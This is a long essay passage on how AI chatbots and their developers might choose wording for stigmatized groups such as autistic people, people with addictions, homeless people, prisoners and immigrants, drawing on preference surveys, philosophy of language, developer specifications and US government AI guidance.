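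The smaller Dutch survey is the best check on both explanations. Bosman and Thijs recruited through personal contacts and disability advocacy networks, and their participants were 30 on average, so the sample resembled the English-speaking ones. Participants still rated person-first wording higher. But the difference was only half a point, and the average rating for identity-first wording was exactly neutral. "You have autism" is also more ordinary than "you are a person with autism". Recruitment and age probably explain some, but not all, of the gap between the countries.

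Language and culture remain as possible explanations. Grammar can't be the reason, because Dutch, like English, puts adjectives before nouns. Bosman and Thijs suggest that identity-first terms may sound worse in Dutch because Dutch speakers often swear with the names of diseases. Buijsman and colleagues mention that Dutch culture values modesty and conformity, which might discourage people from displaying an autistic identity. Neither team tested its explanation.

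*Autism-Related Language Preferences of French-Speaking Autistic Adults*, by Geelhand, Papastamou and colleagues, found a preference for identity-first terms, so the divide isn't simply between English and other languages either. Keating and colleagues found no significant differences between six English-speaking countries in the terms people accepted for an autistic person. An operator could reasonably use one English default in all six, but should not translate it into Dutch without asking Dutch users.

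### Parents, and people the surveys miss

Parents often answer for autistic people who can't fill in a questionnaire. Of the 286 Dutch parents, 82.5% preferred person-first wording, an even larger majority than among the adults. However, Disability Scoop's *‘Autistic’ Or ‘Person With Autism’?* (2022) reports that most of the 81 parents in the American survey preferred identity-first language. In that survey, only the 207 professionals and the 44 other relatives and friends leaned toward person-first terms.

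Dutch parents and Dutch autistic adults were also talking about rather different people. About 15% of the parents' children had an IQ of 70 or below, the usual range for intellectual disability, compared with fewer than 1% of the adults who answered for themselves. About 71% of those adults reported an IQ above 115, compared with about 16% of the general population. Many of these scores were estimates, but the sample clearly did not represent all autistic adults.

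*Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language*, a systematic review, found seven studies of which terms autistic adults consider acceptable. Across the studies, between about 40% and 97% of participants accepted identity-first terms, and between 5% and 53% accepted person-first ones. According to the review, few participants are likely to have had an intellectual disability. The studies therefore provide little evidence of what autistic people with intellectual disabilities want to be called, even though people with intellectual disabilities started the People First movement.

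### What a preference reveals about a user

Bury, Jellett and colleagues, in *Understanding language preference*, examined what might explain these choices among 198 autistic adults in Australia. People with a stronger autistic identity liked identity-first terms more and found them less offensive, while the reverse was true of people who had experienced and internalized more stigma. Neither factor predicted what people thought of person-first terms.

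These are correlations, so identity might shape the preference, or years of using the word "autistic" might strengthen the identity. Either way, "autistic person" may please a confident user but hurt one who is ashamed of the diagnosis, because it can seem to confirm their self-stigma.

A language model that guessed a user's preferred wording from details such as when they were diagnosed would often be wrong. Bosman and Thijs found that adults who had spent more of their lives without a diagnosis tended to favor identity-first wording, apparently because they saw little benefit in person-first wording. Yet the older Dutch adults who worked on *From diagnosis to dialogue*, a project about late diagnosis, preferred person-first wording.

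Correcting a user's wording would be worse than guessing which words they prefer. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* notes that the identity-first norm in online autistic communities may alienate members who prefer other words or feel that others are policing theirs. A user who writes "I have autism" and is lectured about "autistic person" would have the same experience with a chatbot.

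### Words people keep for themselves

A survey question about what people call themselves can mislead about what they want others to call them. At Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, for example, members customarily introduce themselves by first name and add "and I'm an alcoholic". Everyone in the room applies the word to themselves, so it doesn't separate "us" from "them" in the way Link and Phelan describe, but it can when an employer or a doctor uses it.

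In *There's a lot of people who love them*, Sundaram, Sato and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians and 11 hospital patients in Boston who had used drugs within the past year. Some patients called themselves addicts but did not want staff to do so. One said, "when I call myself an addict, it's fine." Another hated the word so much that they refused to say it even at Narcotics Anonymous, where members introduce themselves in similar terms, and preferred "I'm in recovery". A third didn't mind the word, saying "I'm a user, I'm an addict, so what?"

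The patients wanted staff to use plain, respectful language. They suggested using the patient's name or "person who uses drugs", and some preferred "addicted to" over "addict". Several thought behavior mattered more than vocabulary, because they could see contempt in a nurse's face. A chatbot can convey respect only through its wording and its advice.

Eleven people can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. Clinicians also referred the patients to the study, and people who distrust hospitals would be less likely to agree to a recorded interview in one. Sundaram and colleagues cite two larger studies with similar findings. Gazzola and colleagues surveyed patients in methadone programs, who preferred that clinicians say "person with an addiction" or "person with substance use disorder". Pivovarova and Stein found that the preferences of people in early recovery from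 heroin use were consistent with person-first guidelines, although some called themselves addicts.

Autistic people make the same distinction. One of Bosman and Thijs's participants said they knew what they meant when they used an identity-first term themselves, but often suspected a negative meaning when someone else used it.

A reclaimed term is a former insult that members of a group now use for themselves. "Queer" is the best-known example, and some activists have reclaimed "fat" in the same way. None of the surveys described here asked people with obesity whether they use "fat" this way, so the surveys give a developer no basis for making it a model's default term or for having the model object when a user says it.

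When a user writes "I'm an alcoholic, nine years sober", a model rarely needs a noun for that person. It can write "you" and "your drinking", and repeat "nine years sober" to acknowledge the achievement. Replacing the user's word with "person with alcohol use disorder" would correct someone who had chosen the word deliberately. If the model wrote "alcoholics like you", it would be using the word as an outsider.

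### Deafness, homelessness and prison

Surveys sometimes measure the opinions of people outside the group. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, asked 238 young adults which form they would use in conversation. Participants preferred person-first wording for most disabilities but identity-first wording for sensory ones such as blindness, which matches what many Deaf and blind advocates ask for. But only 16% of the participants, about 38 people, had a disability, so the result mostly describes non-disabled students and provides very little evidence of what deaf people want.

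A Deaf user who belongs to a signing community will probably expect "Deaf person", but someone who lost their hearing at 70 may have no connection with that community and may prefer to talk about "hearing loss". A model could not tell from the word "deaf" in a medical record which of these users it was dealing with.

*Terms That Refer to Homeless Populations* reports a 2020 online survey of 6,607 Americans with low or middle incomes, of whom 1,346 had been homeless at some point. The researchers asked participants what they would call someone they saw sleeping on the streets.

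| Term used with friends and family | Have been homeless | Never homeless |
|---|---|---|
| homeless person | 57% | 77% |
| person experiencing homelessness | 25% | 14% |
| unsheltered individual | 13% | 7% |
| street person | 5% | 3% |

In a separate survey of 354 service providers, researchers and policy makers, the most common choice was "person experiencing homelessness". The preferences of people who had been homeless thus fell between those of professionals and those of the rest of the public. Most people who had been homeless used the plain adjective "homeless", which suggests that few find it very offensive.

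But the question was about describing a stranger, and people don't always want to be called by the word they use for others. The survey included nobody who was homeless at the time, and "unhoused" was not an option. Some homeless people don't want to be put in a category at all. Poynter (2022), a journalism institute, quotes a speaker who had heard the objection "What's wrong with just calling me Bob?" When a user asks where to sleep tonight, a model can list shelters without using a label for the user.

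Evidence about what people in prison want to be called is weaker still. The Marshall Project's *Inmate. Prisoner. Other. Discussed* (2015) reports a survey of the criminal justice news site's readers. Of the more than 200 who responded, 38% preferred "incarcerated person", 23% "prisoner" and nearly 10% "inmate", while 30% wanted something else, such as "person in prison" or the person's name. At least one respondent had been in prison, but the rest could have been any of the site's readers, including lawyers and relatives.

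Six years later, The Marshall Project cited these responses in *What Words We Use and Avoid When Covering People and Incarceration* (2021), correctly describing them as evidence of what its readers prefer. Citing them as evidence of what prisoners prefer would be a mistake. In The Marshall Project's *People First Language Matters. So Does the Rest of the Story* (2021), an interviewee says that friends who had been incarcerated had bigger concerns than the word "inmate". Prison Journalism Project, which publishes incarcerated writers, says in its *Prison Journalism Navigator* that some of them prefer "prisoner" and that preferences may vary by region. A user with experience of prison may therefore find "incarcerated person" no more respectful than "prisoner", and possibly a little stiff.

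### How people react to a word they dislike

People may prefer one term without being harmed by the other. Measuring harm requires experiments like those on outsiders' attitudes, but with members of the group as participants.

*Extending the Social Category Label Effect to Stigmatized Groups*, by Matsick, Kruk and their colleagues, tested the label "homosexual". The word is a useful comparison because psychiatrists in the United States used it as a diagnosis until 1973, and style guides now advise against it. The three experiments had 831 participants, but around 360 of them were heterosexual, so the evidence about lesbian and gay people comes from at most about 470.

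The first experiment tested Matsick and Kruk's prediction that reading "homosexual" makes people feel worse about themselves. The 206 participants, nearly all lesbian or gay, filled in standard questionnaires about identity, mood and self-stigma. Half saw "homosexual" in the questions and half saw "lesbian/gay". None of the 14 measures showed the predicted harm. Eleven showed no significant difference, and on the other three, people who saw "homosexual" gave slightly more positive answers, including less self-stigma (d of 0.30 to 0.42). Matsick and Kruk treat these three results cautiously, and with so many measures some could be due to chance.

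In the second experiment, 332 people judged a form that asked for their sexual orientation. Lesbian and gay participants liked the form less when it offered "homosexual" as an answer than when it offered "lesbian/gay" (an average of 3.32 against 3.91 out of 5). The standard errors imply a large effect, with d around 0.8. Lesbian and gay participants also expected a doctor's office that used the "homosexual" form to be less welcoming and understanding (3.21 against 3.72, or a d of about 0.5). Heterosexual participants reacted much the same to both forms, so a developer who tested the wording only on them would have missed the problem.

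The effect was probably larger because everyone looked at both versions of the form before rating one, which drew attention to the difference. Someone who sees "homosexual" on a single form may barely notice it.

The third experiment used a text message saying that the office was holding a diversity workshop because "so many of our coworkers are" either "lesbian and gay" or "homosexuals". This time heterosexual participants reacted to the wording too. Both groups considered the person who wrote "homosexuals" less accepting (3.07 against 3.73 on a six-point scale) and more closed-minded, and were somewhat less willing to be close to them. The wording did not significantly change how participants would feel about having the writer as their doctor or teacher. "Homosexuals" is a noun label and "lesbian and gay" is not, so some of the effect may come from this grammatical difference rather than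 from the word itself.

Together, the experiments suggest that a disliked word affects what people think of whoever uses it more than what they think of themselves. A gay user who reads "homosexuals" in a chatbot's answer about sexual health may wonder whether the rest of the answer is prejudiced or out of date, even if the word doesn't make them feel ashamed. The word does some harm if that doubt leads the user to ignore good advice or withhold relevant facts.

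The Center for Media Engagement showed news articles to people in recovery from substance use disorder, people who had experienced homelessness and people with a disability, according to Editor & Publisher's *Person-centered terms encourage stigmatized groups’ trust in news*. Resolve Philly, which took part in the research, reports in its summary, *Study* (2022), that participants trusted an article more when it used person-centered terms for their group instead of stigmatizing ones. They were also more likely to feel that the article treated the group as human, and people in recovery felt that it represented them more accurately.

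The terms did not affect whether participants would engage with the news or share their own story with a journalist, so higher trust on a questionnaire may not change what a user does. The summary gives no effect sizes. The comparison was with terms already considered stigmatizing, so it doesn't help in choosing between two respectful ones. The findings support avoiding "addict" as the default when someone in recovery asks a chatbot about relapse, but they don't support any particular replacement.

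### Choosing a default for a divided group

Suppose 70% of a group prefer term A and 30% prefer term B, and a model has no clue which kind of user it is talking to. Choosing A seems obvious, and it is right if everyone minds the other term equally. It may be wrong if B's supporters can't stand A while A's supporters barely care. One way to take this into account is to multiply the number of people who would get the wrong term by how much they would mind:

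Cost of using A = share who prefer B × how much they mind A

Cost of using B = share who prefer A × how much they mind B

In the table, 1 stands for mild annoyance and 4 for serious offense. The weights are invented for illustration.

| How much people mind the other term | Cost of using A | Cost of using B | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides: 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | A |
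| A's supporters: 1; B's supporters: 4 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | B |

If 70% of a group prefer term A and 30% prefer term B, B becomes the better default when its supporters mind A more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as much as A's supporters mind B. A larger majority raises that threshold. With the American autism figures it would be about 6.7 (0.87 ÷ 0.13), so identity-first wording would remain the better default unless the minority minded it far more than the majority minded the alternative. With the Dutch figures, identity-first wording would become the better default only if the 22.7% who prefer it minded person-first wording about three times as much as the 68.3% mind identity-first wording.

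A compromise term can be better than both A and B. If everyone minded a term C slightly, at 0.5, the average objection would be 0.5, which is worse than A in the first row but better than either A or B in the second. "Person on the autism spectrum" might be such a compromise for some audiences, though only a survey that includes it can show whether people find it tolerable.

Most preference surveys ask only which term people like best. A better survey would ask people to rate how much each term would bother them, and would specify who is using it. In an earlier Australian survey that Buijsman and colleagues describe, "autistic" was the favorite term of 38% of autistic adults and the least favorite of 28%, so a count of favorites would have hidden a good deal of dislike. The dyslexia ratings are easier to act on because the most popular term, "dyslexic", was also the one people rejected least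 often. Only 6.1% rejected it, compared with 27.9% for "person with dyslexia".

Keates, Martin and Waldock (2024), in *Autistic People's Perspectives on Functioning Labels and Associated Reasons, and Community Connectedness*, recommend describing autism with the term that people find least offensive, which they take to be identity-first, instead of waiting for a consensus. Buijsman and colleagues start from the majority's preference but accept that it may need to be overridden if a term has a strong negative effect on a small group.

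The calculation has weaknesses. It assumes that a score of 4 means the same to everyone and that the group's preferences should decide the matter. It also treats many mild annoyances as equal to a few serious ones, and it gives survey respondents who feel strongly a reason to exaggerate. The shares should describe the people who will read the answers, because a chatbot for newly diagnosed adults could need a different default from one for autistic activists, even in the same country.

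The model's default wording matters most before the user has revealed a preference. "I'm autistic" is fairly good evidence that the user will accept "autistic" from a chatbot. "I'm an addict" is much weaker evidence, because some of the patients in Boston used that word for themselves but resented it when anyone else did.

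## Who should have the say over a contested term

Choosing a default term by counting the preferences of the people it describes assumes that they should decide. Clinicians, editors and legislators also claim a say, and the company that trains a model ends up choosing a term whether or not it wants to.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a word like "alcoholic" raises several questions: which drinkers it covers, what to call the woman's brother when talking to him, and how to describe heavy drinkers in general. A person may be well placed to answer one but not another.

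### The person addressed

The case for letting people choose the words used to describe them is like the case for letting them choose their names. If Robert asks his colleagues not to call him Bob, he doesn't have to prove that "Bob" harms him, because he has to live with the name and the change takes his colleagues almost no effort. The same goes for a man who calls himself an alcoholic. Morris, Boness and Hartwell (2025), in *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, recommend avoiding "alcoholic" but make an exception for people who apply it to themselves, because the label helps some of them acknowledge the problem or manage their shame.

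Unlike a personal name, the name of a condition carries a factual claim about the person. A user who says he is bipolar because his mood changes over the course of a day is probably mistaken, and a model that simply agrees will misinform him. A person's choice of term for himself also doesn't settle what to call anyone else. A woman who calls herself a junkie has not given people permission to call her neighbor one, and a woman who asks about her brother's drinking can't choose the term for him.

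These objections limit the individual's authority but don't remove it. A model can avoid a word the user dislikes and still question the user's self-diagnosis. OpenAI takes a similarly limited view in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under the October 29, 2026 version, a model should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference. A man who once asked for help with a speech beginning "I'm an addict" has therefore not asked the model to call him an addict from then on.

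When a model writes for a general audience, as in a leaflet about addiction, it has no individual's preference to follow. The obvious authority is then the group the term describes.

### The group, and who speaks for it

The best-known defense of the group's claim is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job after a senior scientist repeatedly groped her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened. She wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and her application failed. Wood then met other women with similar stories, and together they settled on the phrase "sexual harassment".

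Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation a hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little influence on the shared vocabulary. Stigmatized groups have filled such gaps. Autistic people on mailing lists developed the idea of "neurodiversity" in the 1990s. The term "voice hearer", from a movement that began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s, lets people describe hearing voices without accepting that it is a symptom of illness.

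Fricker's argument applies less well to a choice between synonyms such as "autistic person" and "person with autism", where nobody lacks a word. But other philosophers, including Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson, have pointed out that a marginalized group often already has good words that outsiders refuse to learn. A model that always changed "voice hearer" to "patient with auditory hallucinations" could have the same effect as that refusal.

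None of this shows who speaks for the group. In 2021 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for autistic people aged eight or over who need a caregiver available around the clock. Most of them have little speech or an IQ below 50, so few could take part in the debate that followed. Several parents' organizations welcomed the term because they felt that research and services had come to overlook their children. Many autistic self-advocates objected that it revived the old division into high and low functioning.

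Parents who care for autistic adults with high support needs know a lot about them, but not everything. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* describes a workshop in Sydney with 17 such parents. Asked to design a useful technology, one father's group drew a robot cat based on a Japanese cartoon character. He wanted it to learn his daughter's "special terminology" and translate it for other carers and for her parents. He had noticed that she used words in her own way, which no survey would have revealed, but he still felt he needed an interpreter.

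Unlike a survey, an organization can explain why it prefers a term, but its members chose to join and may not be typical of the group. "Latinx", a gender-neutral word for Latinos, spread through American universities and companies, yet only 3% of Hispanic adults used it for themselves in a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center. A survey can reveal an organization's mistake about its own members, but it can't give autistic adults who fill in questionnaires the right to choose the term for those who can't, and it doesn't give parents that right either.

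It is reasonable to give the most weight to the views of people in the same situation as those described, then to the views of people who know them well. It is also reasonable to check whether someone can answer before assuming they can't. Researchers can use pictures or simple spoken choices instead of a questionnaire, and can note which words upset someone. Until they have done this, a model can often avoid the disputed label by describing the facts, for example "an autistic man who speaks a few words and needs someone with him all day".

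### Clinicians and classification bodies

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other people who could tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Tyler Burge gave a medical example a few years later. A patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh, and the doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints. The patient accepts that he was wrong rather than insisting that he was using "arthritis" in his own sense.

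Ordinary speakers let doctors settle what many medical words refer to. A user who thinks he is bipolar wants to know whether he has the condition psychiatrists call bipolar disorder, so a model that let him define the term would not answer his question.

Putnam's argument does not show that experts should decide which word is respectful. A botanist knows which trees are elms but would have no special say if "elm" became an insult. Likewise, a psychiatrist can tell who has schizophrenia without being the right person to choose between "schizophrenic" and "person with schizophrenia".

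Experts also disagree about what some terms cover. Under the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, someone who meets two of eleven criteria within a year has at least mild alcohol use disorder. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, keeps the term "alcohol dependence" and requires two of three central features, such as impaired control over drinking. A drinker could therefore have alcohol use disorder under DSM-5 without being dependent under ICD-11. Morris and colleagues recommend "alcohol use disorder" for more severe problems but add that the public probably understands "alcohol dependence" better.

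Botanists who disagree about elms can examine the trees, but drinking problems range from slight to severe without an obvious break, so where to draw the line depends partly on what the diagnosis is for. The philosopher Sally Haslanger's work is therefore more useful here than Putnam's. In a 2000 essay on gender and race, Haslanger proposed asking what we want a concept for and then defining it to suit that purpose. She wanted a concept that would help fight injustice, so she defined "woman" partly by social subordination.

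In 2025, an international commission proposed the term "clinical obesity" for people whose excess fat already impairs their organs or daily activities, and "preclinical obesity" for people whose excess fat does not. The old definition relied mainly on weight and height. The commission wanted the new one to help people who are ill get treatment without labeling every heavy person as ill.

Changing a definition for a purpose can harm people whom that purpose overlooks. Haslanger wanted her definition of "woman" to serve justice, but Katharine Jenkins objected that it excluded some trans women. An insurer might use the term "preclinical obesity" to justify refusing treatment. Haslanger's approach at least requires people to state their purpose, so those affected can dispute it. Clinicians know better than anyone which symptoms occur together and which treatments work, but this doesn't entitle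 them to choose the purpose alone. A model that uses "preclinical obesity" should also explain it, since a reader could easily take it to mean "not yet obese".

### Common usage

A model could instead use whatever words most people use. Readers would understand the answer, and no one would have to appoint an authority. Morris and colleagues note that the public is not very familiar with terms like "alcohol use disorder". The sister might not connect the phrase with her brother, and she might search for help under "alcoholism".

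But when a word is common, so are the stereotypes attached to it. "Retarded" was ordinary English for decades. Common usage also wouldn't have helped Carmita Wood, because it had no term for what had happened to her.

Common usage does determine which words a reader is likely to know. A model can mention the common term without adopting it as its own, by writing "alcohol use disorder, which many people call alcoholism" the first time. After that it can use the clinical term or write "his drinking".

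### Whether new names wear out

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 1994 newspaper essay, and later in *The Blank Slate* (2002), that renaming something stigmatized does not change people's attitudes toward it for long. People introduce a polite word, it picks up the bad associations of the thing it names, and they have to introduce another. Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill.

Some names for conditions, such as "moron", have become insults. The Spastics Society, a British charity for people with cerebral palsy, renamed itself Scope in 1994 because "spastic" had become a playground insult. Some children then reportedly began calling each other "scopers".

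Other replacements have lasted, such as "Down syndrome" for "mongolism". The old name came from a nineteenth-century doctor's theory that the condition was a reversion to a supposedly lower race. In 1961 a group of geneticists asked in *The Lancet* for a new name, and the World Health Organization dropped the old one in 1965 after Mongolia objected. The change removed the false claim about race, regardless of what people later thought of the condition. "Down syndrome" has been in use for some sixty years, and most people with the condition and their families still accept it, while "mongol" has become far more offensive.

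The euphemism treadmill also doesn't make changing a term worthless. If the new term takes thirty years to become an insult, a generation has been able to use it. The linguist John McWhorter accepts most of Pinker's account, but concludes that we should expect to replace such words regularly. Pinker doesn't recommend using the old insults, and he expects names to stop changing once people respect the group. Developers should conclude only that any word list will need revising.

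However, when terms change often, people who missed the latest change can seem rude without meaning to be, which is part of the complaint about word policing. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the journalist George Packer argued that a few specialists write language guides, institutions adopt them without debate, and the recommended phrases often blur unpleasant facts. The history of "Latinx" suggests that Packer has a point about who writes the guides.

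The complaint is stronger against a chatbot that corrects its users' words than against the chatbot's own choice of words, because the chatbot has to use some word and nobody has to copy it. Packer's point about blurring has to be checked term by term. It holds when "person with prior convictions" replaces "habitual offender", but not when "person with schizophrenia" replaces "schizophrenic", because the new term conveys everything the old one did.

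### How Japan renamed schizophrenia

From 1937 the Japanese name for schizophrenia was *seishin bunretsu byo*, or "mind-split disease", a fairly literal translation of the English word's Greek roots. The name suggested to many people that the patient's mind had broken apart permanently. Japanese hospitals had also kept many patients for years in poor conditions, which added to the impression that nobody recovered. Psychiatrists disliked telling patients their diagnosis.

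In 1993 a national federation of patients' families asked the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology for a less demeaning Japanese name for schizophrenia. The candidates included a phonetic spelling of the English word, a name honoring Kraepelin and Bleuler as the first psychiatrists to describe the condition, and *togo shitcho sho*, usually translated as "integration disorder". The Society adopted the last of these in August 2002. The health ministry accepted the new name for official documents, and in 2005 parliament wrote it into the mental health law.

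Besides replacing an unpleasant word, the Society did what Haslanger describes and changed what psychiatrists were supposed to mean by the diagnosis. The old name was associated with the idea of a single disease that usually gets worse. The Society linked the new name to the theory that stress brings on symptoms in vulnerable people, and to the message that many patients recover with treatment and support.

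The psychiatrist Mitsumoto Sato reported the early results in *Renaming schizophrenia* (2006). Seven months after the change, the new name had replaced the old one in about 78% of cases. The share of patients whose doctors told them their diagnosis rose from 36.7% to 69.7% in three years. In one prefecture, 86% of psychiatrists found the new name more suitable for telling patients their diagnosis.

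Sato compared disclosure in Japan before and after the name change, but not with a similar country that kept the old name. Japanese doctors were becoming more open with patients generally, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. But disclosure nearly doubled in three years, and psychiatrists considered the new name easier to use with patients, so the change probably helped. The evidence on stigma is weaker. Takahashi and colleagues (2009) used a sorting task, similar in principle to the one Ashford used for addiction terms, and found that young Japanese people associated the new name less strongly with "criminal", though this doesn't show that anyone treated patients better.

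Relatives asked for the name change, doctors decided on it, and the state then adopted it. Patients had little part in this, and most could hardly have campaigned, because before the change nearly two-thirds of them had not heard from their doctors that they had the illness. A survey of people who knew they had schizophrenia would have missed the patients whom the old name affected most.

### The developer

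The best argument for letting a developer decide is practical. Training gives a model some default wording, and only the developer can change that default for everyone, test the result and take responsibility for it. Operators and users can override the default, but most will never think to.

OpenAI is reluctant to claim much moral authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers models to follow a chain of command running from OpenAI to developers to users. This helps when someone has given an instruction about wording, but otherwise the model still has to choose a term for the brother's condition.

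OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that under the October 2026 revision, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. By default, though, a model should approach questions objectively. It may take a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but it shouldn't guess that they want one. It should also follow relevant social and professional norms.

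A term for a stigmatized group could fall under any of these rules, and they can lead to different wording. Suppose a user asks why "junkies" relapse. If the word is a matter of style, the model might reuse it. If it expresses a view of drug users, the model shouldn't assume that the user wants that view in the answer. Professional norms would favor "people with a substance use disorder". The last two rules seem more persuasive because "junkie" insults people who are not in the conversation, but a developer who wanted consistent answers would have to put that preference in writing.

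Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the new examples throughout the document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec is clearer about conflicts between instructions and inferred preferences. KIberblick reports that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level, so a clinic's list of terms in the system prompt takes priority over a model's guess about what the user likes.

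Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum and generally avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals do with the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also trains Claude to use neutral terminology.

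Someone also has to decide which terms are neutral, and a doctor and a drug users' organization may disagree about whether "person with a substance use disorder" is. Similarly, a developer that designs a test of even-handedness decides what counts as even-handed. In Anthropic's own 2025 evaluation, which covered political answers in general, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

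Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, defended the company's approach in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She accepts that people disagree about ethics but believes they have much in common across cultures, such as wanting respect and wanting others to look out for them without being paternalistic. This is plausible, but a shared wish for respect doesn't settle which term to use, since People First and the National Federation of the Blind both wanted respect and asked for opposite word orders.

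Critics have also asked whose interests a developer's idea of neutrality serves. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's work on even-handedness as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic has not specified who may change the document or who must approve changes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking members of the public where they disagree with the new Spec, though the company remains free to ignore the replies.

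Developers can answer part of this criticism by publishing their wording rules and the reasons for them, naming who can change the rules, and letting operators and users choose other terms. A drug users' organization could then see that a model's default term comes from a clinical guideline and argue against that choice. At present, the organization would have to infer the rule from the model's answers.

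### The state

Governments have to choose terms for their own laws, and voters can remove officials who choose badly. Legislators have sometimes acted on behalf of the people a term describes. Rosa's Law, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after a campaign by the family of a girl with Down syndrome, replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws. Morris and colleagues quote 2023 New Jersey legislation that replaced "drug addict", "alcoholism" and similar terms with "person with substance use disorder" and "substance use disorder".

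Even a well-meant law that replaces terms in statutes can change whom those statutes cover, which a style guide would not do. New Jersey's list of terms to replace includes those for alcohol and substance "use". If a provision had covered anyone who used a drug, rewording it to cover people with a disorder could change who falls under it.

The stronger objection to state authority is that a government can favor its own side's vocabulary, and the next government may reverse the choice. The main American test is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, and which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The order classes "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a harmful ideology, and one of its complaints concerns wording. It cites a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear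 apocalypse.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued guidance on the order that December. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires models to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires them to be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

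The guidance doesn't list required or forbidden words, but an agency could still decide that a default term expresses an ideological judgment. That seems more likely for terms about gender or race, which the order discusses, than for "alcohol use disorder", which federal health agencies recommend. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt or specifications, so a developer that publishes its wording rule should be better placed to meet that requirement than one that keeps it secret.

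Agencies must put these requirements into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. They must also give their staff a way to report answers that break the rules, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

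A government that specifies the wording of its own chatbot acts much like a clinic or any other operator. It also influences what other people read if a company changes the default for all users to keep a federal contract. Agencies don't require this, but it may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. The company could instead write separate instructions for government customers, which would leave everyone else's answers unchanged.

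### One default for very many readers

A newspaper that adopts a new term affects its own readers, but they will still see other terms elsewhere. When one model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people, its default can reduce the variety of terms people see. Suppose 60% of writers use "homeless person" and 40% use "person experiencing homelessness". A model that always uses the more common term will leave out the other, which its users would see if they read widely.

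The model's answers then become part of the written record. Suppose models write a quarter of all new text and always choose "homeless person", while human writers don't change at all:

Share of new text using "homeless person" = (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 100%) = 70%

A developer who counted terms in text written with a model would conclude that "homeless person" had become more popular, although nobody had changed their mind. To claim that a default follows common usage, the developer would have to count only text that people wrote without a model.

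People may also pick up words from models. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined transcripts of more than 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and more than 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words it favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than expected from earlier trends. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced this problem by studying 22 million words of unscripted podcast conversation. They also found a rise in words associated with AI, though a moderate one, and no consistent rise in those words' synonyms.

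Neither study proves that models caused the change, because some of these words were already becoming more common. They also don't show that a model's term for a stigmatized group would spread as easily. Few people care whether they say "delve", whereas someone who objects to "unhoused" will notice the word and may avoid it on purpose. Still, the results make it plausible that a model's default term affects how people talk, which is a reason for developers not to settle an ongoing dispute by accident. If a group is divided between two acceptable terms, a model could vary which one it uses across conversations, so that neither disappears.

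### "Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant"

With most illnesses, people who disagree about the words all want patients to do well, but in American arguments about immigration, the words indicate a side. People who want stricter enforcement tend to say "illegal immigrant" or "illegal alien", because they consider breaking the law the main point. People who want to let more immigrants stay tend to say "undocumented immigrant", because they feel that "illegal" condemns the whole person for one act.

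Each term is also partly inaccurate. Many "undocumented" immigrants have documents, including expired visas. "Illegal immigrant" suggests a crime. Crossing the border without inspection is one, but staying after a visa expires is normally a civil violation.

| Who decides | Likely choice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person addressed | Often "undocumented" | Most people who ask about immigration policy are not describing themselves |
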